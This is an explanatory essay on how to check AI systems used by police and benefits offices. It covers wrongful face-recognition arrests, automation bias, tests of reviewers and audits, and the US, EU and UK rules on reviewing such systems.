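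Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to take money from banks. Face recognition pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to press reports from March 2026, a detective looked at Lipps's license and social media photographs and judged that her face, build and hair matched the thief's. Lipps was arrested in July 2025 and said nobody from Fargo had called her first. She spent nearly six months in jail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee when the thief was in Fargo.

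Those records existed throughout, so requesting them in July could have prevented the arrest. The detective did check the match, but only by judging whether the two faces looked alike, as the software had already done. Fargo's police chief acknowledged errors in the case and said the match came from a neighboring force's system, which the department's leaders had not known about and had since barred officers from relying on.

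The third case began with an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents Dillon in a lawsuit against the police, and most of the details come from its side. The left-hand column below follows the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* and its case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*:

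| What happened, according to the ACLU | Check that could have stopped the arrest |
|---|---|
| A sheriff's office employee ran a search with grainy surveillance pictures | Refuse pictures that are too poor for a person to compare |
| The software returned Dillon as a possible match | Have a trained examiner compare the faces without knowing the software's answer |
| A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup | Require evidence that does not depend on Dillon's appearance |
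| Dillon told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of license plate cameras found no trace of his car near the restaurant | Check where Dillon was that day before asking for a warrant |
| The warrant application left out both facts, and also that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant | Require officers to tell the judge about evidence against the match |

The police had more than the software's result, because a witness had identified Dillon. But they also had evidence against the identification, since a man who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular customer. CBS News reports that police used the match to undermine Dillon's alibi. If so, they discounted other evidence because of a machine's result, which is automation bias. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that the charges were later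 dropped. The lead investigator became a corporal that December, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026).

*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes the mistake as treating candidates from a search as probable cause, the level of evidence the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

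The lineups in Detroit and Jacksonville Beach would have seemed like stronger evidence than they were. Suppose that half of the candidates detectives take from a face search are guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty person's photograph 95% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent person chosen for reasons unrelated to appearance only 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to about 90%. But the software chose these innocent people because they look like the culprit. If the witness picks such a person 70% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt only to about 58%. A detective who doesn't know how the suspect was chosen will give both results the same weight.

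### What makes a check work

Reviewers are less likely to adopt a system's errors if they form their own view before seeing its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people. Participants accepted wrong advice from the AI less often with these designs than when they were only shown an explanation of the advice. They disliked the designs that worked best, so managers can expect reviewers to complain about them.

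*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), by Phillips, Yates and colleagues, supports the same idea. People and algorithms judged the same pairs of face pictures independently, and the researchers then combined their ratings. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiner's judgment added information because the examiner had not seen the algorithm's.

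Hiding the model's answer from reviewers takes some care. If the benefits office sends its caseworkers only the 135 files that the model flagged, they know each file was flagged before they open it. The office could mix in 135 unflagged files, which would also uncover some of the fraud that the model misses. But this doubles the work and exposes more honest people to scrutiny, so the check should be limited to records the office already holds. In a police search, the operator could see the candidates' photographs in random order, without scores, mixed with photographs of people the software did not select.

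No experiment has tested a rule that police must find separate evidence before they act on a face match. The support for such a rule comes from the wrongful arrests and from Allegheny County, where screeners who had other information noticed wrong scores. The rule needs to define separate evidence as evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or stolen goods. That definition would exclude an officer's opinion that two pictures match.

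Some indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had volunteers carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. The study tested accountability, not written reasons, and a reviewer can easily write something that only meets the formal requirement. Justin Fox's spreadsheets contained a reason for each grant, but ChatGPT had written it. A useful record would list the evidence other than the system's result, including any that contradicts that result, and name the person who weighed it.

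An office should also track how often its reviewers overrule the system. In the invented fraud example, 95 of the 135 flags were wrong, so good reviewers would overrule about 70% of the flags. If they overrule only 4%, the check isn't working. A 70% rate does not show that the check works, though, because reviewers may be rejecting the wrong flags. The study of judges who overruled an algorithm shows that such records can identify the minority with good judgment, but it did not test whether telling judges their results would improve their decisions. Breaking the rate down by group can reveal patterns like the one found in Kentucky, where judges overruled the same recommendation more readily for Black defendants.

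The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors that the office already knows about. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues used planted targets to keep searchers alert, giving volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Afterwards, the volunteers missed fewer of the rare targets. Police forces and benefits offices could copy this method, but it may help a caseworker reading a file less than it helped volunteers searching pictures of objects.

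Suppose a police force adds 100 known false matches to its operators' work over a month, using photographs of volunteers, half of them white and half Black. If the operators reject 46 of the 50 matches involving white volunteers and 36 of the 50 involving Black volunteers, they let through 8% of the false matches for white volunteers and 28% for Black volunteers. The review would then add its own bias to the software's. With only 50 volunteers in each group, the figures are uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. A supervisor has to remove every planted match before an investigator can act on it.

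## Audits of systems in use and the legal duty to review

Tests and planted errors show how a system and its reviewers perform at one moment. Over the following months, the population the system screens may change, the vendor may update the software, and staff may find new uses for it. An office can catch any resulting bias only by auditing the system in use, that is, by systematically checking its results and records. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all require some public bodies to review their AI. But the EU's main duties do not apply until December 2027, and the US duties come from a memo that members of the public cannot enforce.

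### What appears only in use

The invented benefits office's screen wrongly flags 30% of honest recent immigrants and 5% of other honest claimants. When 190 of the 950 honest claimants were recent immigrants, it wrongly flagged 95 people. If a war abroad brings in refugees and the number of recent immigrants rises to 450 of the 950, the same software will wrongly flag 160.

Laboratory results can also fail to hold in real conditions. The National Physical Laboratory tested the live face recognition software that Essex Police use and found that it recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. When the force tried it on paid actors, it recognised only 50.7%, Biometric Update reports. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, with rates from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men. In the force's trial, the software was more likely to recognise Black people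 than others, and more likely to recognise men than women. The racial gap in the laboratory may have been real but too small for the sample to confirm.

Staff often use a tool for more than its original purpose. An office that buys software to find duplicate claims may start using it to decide which claimants to visit at home, and testing how well it finds duplicates provides no evidence of how well it selects people for visits.

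A software update can change who suffers from a system's mistakes. Suppose the old version of the police complaints tool missed 10 of 200 urgent complaints, scattered across the city. The new version also misses 10, but all 10 are from people who write in broken English. The office would see this only if it had kept its test cases and ran them again after the update. It would also need a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates.

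Appeals bring in facts that no test set contains, such as a residence permit the office lost. But they are a poor guide to who suffers the most errors, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal less often than others. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 citizens and 200 immigrants. If 40 of the citizens appeal but only 20 of the immigrants do, perhaps because they can't read the letter, citizens will appear to suffer twice as many errors as immigrants when they actually suffer half as many. Rechecking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would correct this.

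An office also has to decide how large a change to act on. Suppose staff normally overturn 10% of the complaints tool's answers. In a month with 400 answers they would overturn about 40, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 58, which is three standard deviations higher (one is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6). If the office used the same three-standard-deviation threshold for a minority with only 50 complaints a month, it would not act until staff overturned 12 answers, or 24%. Pooling six months of that group's complaints lowers the threshold to about 15%, but the bias could then go unnoticed for half a year.

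### The records an audit needs

An auditor has to be able to rerun an old case, get the answer the office got, and see what the official did with it. For one claimant whom the benefits office investigated in March, the record might look like this:

| Record | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Fraud model 3.2, threshold 0.60 | Tells an error in this version from one in a later version |
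| Prompt, if the system uses one | The exact wording on that date | Reveals a vague or improper instruction |
| Input | The application as it stood on March 4 | Reveals a misreading |
| Output | A score of 0.71 and the main factors behind it | Establishes what the official saw |
| Official's decision | Name, reasons, and evidence other than the score | Shows whether anyone checked |
| Outcome | No fraud found, benefit paid six weeks late | Shows whether the flag was right and what it cost the claimant |

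The court in the humanities grants case could trace the cancellations to ChatGPT because Justin Fox had pasted its answers into spreadsheets. British police inspectors could not trace face searches that forces never recorded.

Logs also create a privacy risk because they hold sensitive facts about people the office has cleared. An office could delete photographs and bank statements soon after a case closes, and keep the version, threshold, decision and outcome for longer. It could no longer rerun the case, but it could still compare error rates over time.

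### What US federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the main rules for American federal agencies' use of AI. The memo comes from Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and officials usually call it M-25-21. It classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, privacy, safety or access to government services.

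The memo lists uses of AI that are presumed to be high-impact, including police risk scores, face matching, crime forecasts, social media monitoring, asylum risk assessments, benefit fraud detection, limits on the reach of protected speech, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

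For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, if only by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs
- write an impact assessment that covers the data and the effects on civil liberties, with comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk
- monitor the system for harm, including harm from changes in the software or its use
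- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public comment, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and must safely stop any use that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although people should be able to opt out "when possible". That exemption could cover a trial like Amsterdam's, which wrongly flagged real applicants. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

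The memo excludes national security systems and exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. It does not apply to state and local police, who made the wrongful arrests in Detroit and Jacksonville Beach. It also creates no rights for the public, according to a footnote, so someone harmed by an agency cannot sue merely because the agency skipped a test.

### Is "a principal basis" a loophole?

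According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 (12.3%) as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, though these systems were already affecting people. The entries described 2025, before the deadline, and an empty field can mean that an agency ran a test but did not report it.

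The Biden administration had used a broader test covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. One of them sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

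The memo's wording is "a principal basis", so a face match can qualify even when a witness is another principal basis for the arrest. An official who misreads the phrase as "the principal basis" can exclude the match because the arrest also relied on the witness.

Even the correct wording leaves room for argument. If a federal agency had arrested Robert Williams, it could have argued that the lineup was the basis for the arrest and the face match was only a lead. But detectives would not have looked at Williams without the match, so it was clearly a principal basis for investigating him. The memo covers "decisions or actions", and an agency that assessed only the arrest would miss the investigation that made it possible. Fox made a similar argument when he called ChatGPT an "intermediary step", but a judge then examined what he had done with its answers.

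There is a sensible case for the phrase because it limits how many uses need a full review. If each review took 40 hours, one person would need about 69 years to review 3,600 uses, but under nine to review 445. Language models are now built into search boxes and word processors, and almost any of them can influence a decision slightly. Reviewers who had to assess every such tool would have less time for the ones that help to detain people, and might start treating the assessment as paperwork. The memo also allows a use to be high-impact when a human makes the final decision, so an agency cannot avoid that classification merely by adding a human reviewer.

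This is a good argument for having some filter, but a weaker one for letting the agency that wants the tool apply a phrase so open to interpretation. Brookings found that two agencies within Homeland Security read it differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not class uses as high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection did class such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was never the sole basis. Two offices in the Justice Department gave opposite classifications to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

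An experiment would settle many of these cases better than interpreting the phrase. The FBI could give two groups of agents the same 200 old threat reports and show each group the software's ranking for a different half. If the ranking changed whether agents treated a report as urgent for 30 of the reports, the FBI could hardly call its effect minor.

### What agencies published after the deadline

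Shortly after April 3, 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. These are some of the results in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended anything non-compliant |
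| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with the independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for two others |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools, as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The Justice and Homeland Security departments matter most for civil liberties. Brookings counted 170 law enforcement uses at Justice and 86 at Homeland Security. One of the Homeland Security uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and search a database for a match. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this did not excuse the lack of an update, because the department had known the date for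 a year. Without an update, outsiders could not check whether the department had done any testing, though the lack of one does not prove that it had done none.

Waivers have been rare. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that most agencies described a process for granting waivers, and none reported having granted one. After the deadline, the Energy Department listed a waiver of independent review for a Los Alamos document search tool that it had already classed as not high-impact. Reclassifying a use as not high-impact removes all the requirements, so an agency has little reason to apply for a waiver.

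### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds companies as well as public bodies. It bans some practices, including using only a profile of someone's traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, migration and public benefits.

A company that provides a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. It must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. For face recognition searches, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work, where a false match can do the most harm.

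A public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most of the listed systems. The assessment must cover whom the system will affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must then monitor the system, and it must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since the scholars who lost their humanities grants in April 2025 waited 13 months for a judgment.

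The Act has a filter similar to the "principal basis" one. A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the duties if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only prepares files. But one that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a welfare agency could not exempt a fraud score by calling it one factor among several.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, postponed them. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The 2024 text also gave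 public authorities until August 2030 to fix high-risk systems that they were already using when the duties began.

Testing for bias may require data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU privacy law restricts. Since July 27, 2026, a new Article 4a has given developers a broader legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that organizations that use a high-risk system but did not develop it may also do this, but only when strictly necessary to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination. A welfare agency could therefore check, without waiting for 2027, whether its model singles out one ethnic group.

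### The UK equality duty and the Bridges ruling

British public bodies have had a duty to look for bias since long before AI laws were drafted. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination whenever they carry out their functions. The leading case on AI is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, complained that police cameras had scanned his face while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest three months later.

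The Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was deficient as a result. The force had also never tried to find out, directly or through an independent test, whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The last ground is the important one for audits because the force broke the law by failing to investigate whether the software was biased, even though the court had no clear evidence that it was. The vendor had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. The force also argued that an officer checked every match before acting. The court replied that the duty concerns how an authority makes its decision, and that people make mistakes too, especially when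 they identify faces.

A duty of process is limited because an authority may comply with it by testing its software, finding a bias and considering it properly, even if it then keeps using the software. The Home Office commissioned an independent test of the police database software, but it had the draft findings for about 20 months before the data protection regulator learned of them.

Courts have not treated *Bridges* as a ban. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court has since found the London force's policy lawful under human rights law, with "clear, precise and effective safeguards". Clear rules about where the cameras go resolve the first complaint in *Bridges*, but the equality duty continues for as long as a force uses the software.

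### What the Information Commissioner's audits examine

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has been auditing police forces one by one. After the first audit, of the South Wales and Gwent forces, the ICO (2025) warned that the result did not give other forces "the green light". Computer Weekly pointed out that the published summary gave few details beyond how urgent each recommendation was and which type of face recognition it concerned.

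In March 2026, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* called on all police forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the system's design, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. Including watchlists is welcome, because even a perfectly accurate camera will watch one group more closely if that group is overrepresented on the list. The ICO's audit of Essex Police, which had already suspended its cameras, found a "reasonable" level of assurance, but that grade covers how the force handled data protection and is not an assessment of the software.

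*Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* (Winson) reports that by August 2026 the ICO had audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The weaknesses included unclear responsibility, poor records, images kept too long, and inadequate checks for accuracy and bias. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that compliance was worse for searches of stored photographs than for live cameras. The Home Office's test found racial bias in the same type of search.

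Accepting a recommendation is voluntary, but the ICO can also issue orders. In October 2026 it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a crime-reporting platform (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). The case shows that the ICO is willing to use its binding powers against a police force, although the failings did not concern face recognition.

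William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, monitors police use of biometrics and cameras. He welcomed the government's promise that its planned oversight body will have powers to enforce compliance. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks whether the body will have enough money and who will decide if a particular use is acceptable, questions the government has not yet answered.

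### Who can see a system, and who can stop it

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's own staff | Nearly everything, except what the vendor withholds | Weak, because their managers chose the system | Immediate, if managers agree |
| Regulator | Can demand records, but has to know what to ask for | Strong | Can issue binding orders |
| Court | Can order disclosure and hear sworn testimony | Strong | Strongest, but someone has to sue |
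| Journalists | Leaks, public records requests and voluntary disclosure | Strong | None, except through publicity |

Internal reviewers act the fastest. Essex Police and Amsterdam both stopped their own systems without waiting for a court ruling. But an internal reviewer who finds something embarrassing may not report it, and M-25-21 requires only a reviewer from inside the same agency.

Courts learn the most about what officials were thinking. Fox had to explain under oath why a documentary about a massacre counted as "DEI", which no regulator or reporter could have made him do. But court cases are slow. Bridges waited more than two and a half years from the first scan to the ruling, and by then the cameras had scanned many other people.

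Journalists can investigate a system without a complaint or a legal mandate. ProPublica obtained the code of the veterans' contracts tool and found that it read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, but by then the department had cancelled some of the contracts. Publicity works best when someone with power acts on the findings, so an agency that publishes its test results makes every outside reviewer more effective.

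### Notice and appeal

None of these reviewers can look at every case. The person affected often knows at once that something is wrong, but can object only if they learn what the office relied on. The letters that ended the humanities grants did not mention ChatGPT or its explanations.

In the United States, due process can require notice and a hearing even if an AI policy does not. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. A system's error rate bears directly on the risk of a mistake. If an audit finds that 70% of a fraud screen's flags are wrong, the case for hearing the people it flags before cutting off their benefits is very strong.

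M-25-21 is weaker on this point than the Biden administration memo it replaced, which required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The current minimum practices don't require that notice. They provide for an appeal "when appropriate," but the people affected may never learn that there is anything to appeal. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements.

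A useful notice from the benefits office might read:

> We are checking your application because a computer program gave it a score of 0.71, above our limit of 0.60. The main reasons were two changes of address this year and a gap in your income records. The score does not mean you did anything wrong. If either fact is incorrect, you have until May 12 to tell us. Someone who has not worked on your case will review it, and your payments will continue until then.

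Officials can fairly withhold the exact formula from such letters, since revealing it may teach cheats how to avoid suspicion. That concern doesn't justify withholding the claimant's own address history, which is hardly a secret and which only the claimant can correct. Police have a stronger reason for silence while a suspect might flee or destroy evidence, but that reason mostly disappears after an arrest. A defense lawyer who knows the case began with a face search can then ask for the original picture and the other candidates on the list.

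An appeal also corrects only one file. If a claimant proves that the software read a yearly income as a monthly one, the office can search its records for other people whose income the same version misread. In the earlier example of 300 wrongful refusals, only 60 people appealed. If the refusals had a common cause, the other 240 would get their money only if the office searched for their cases.
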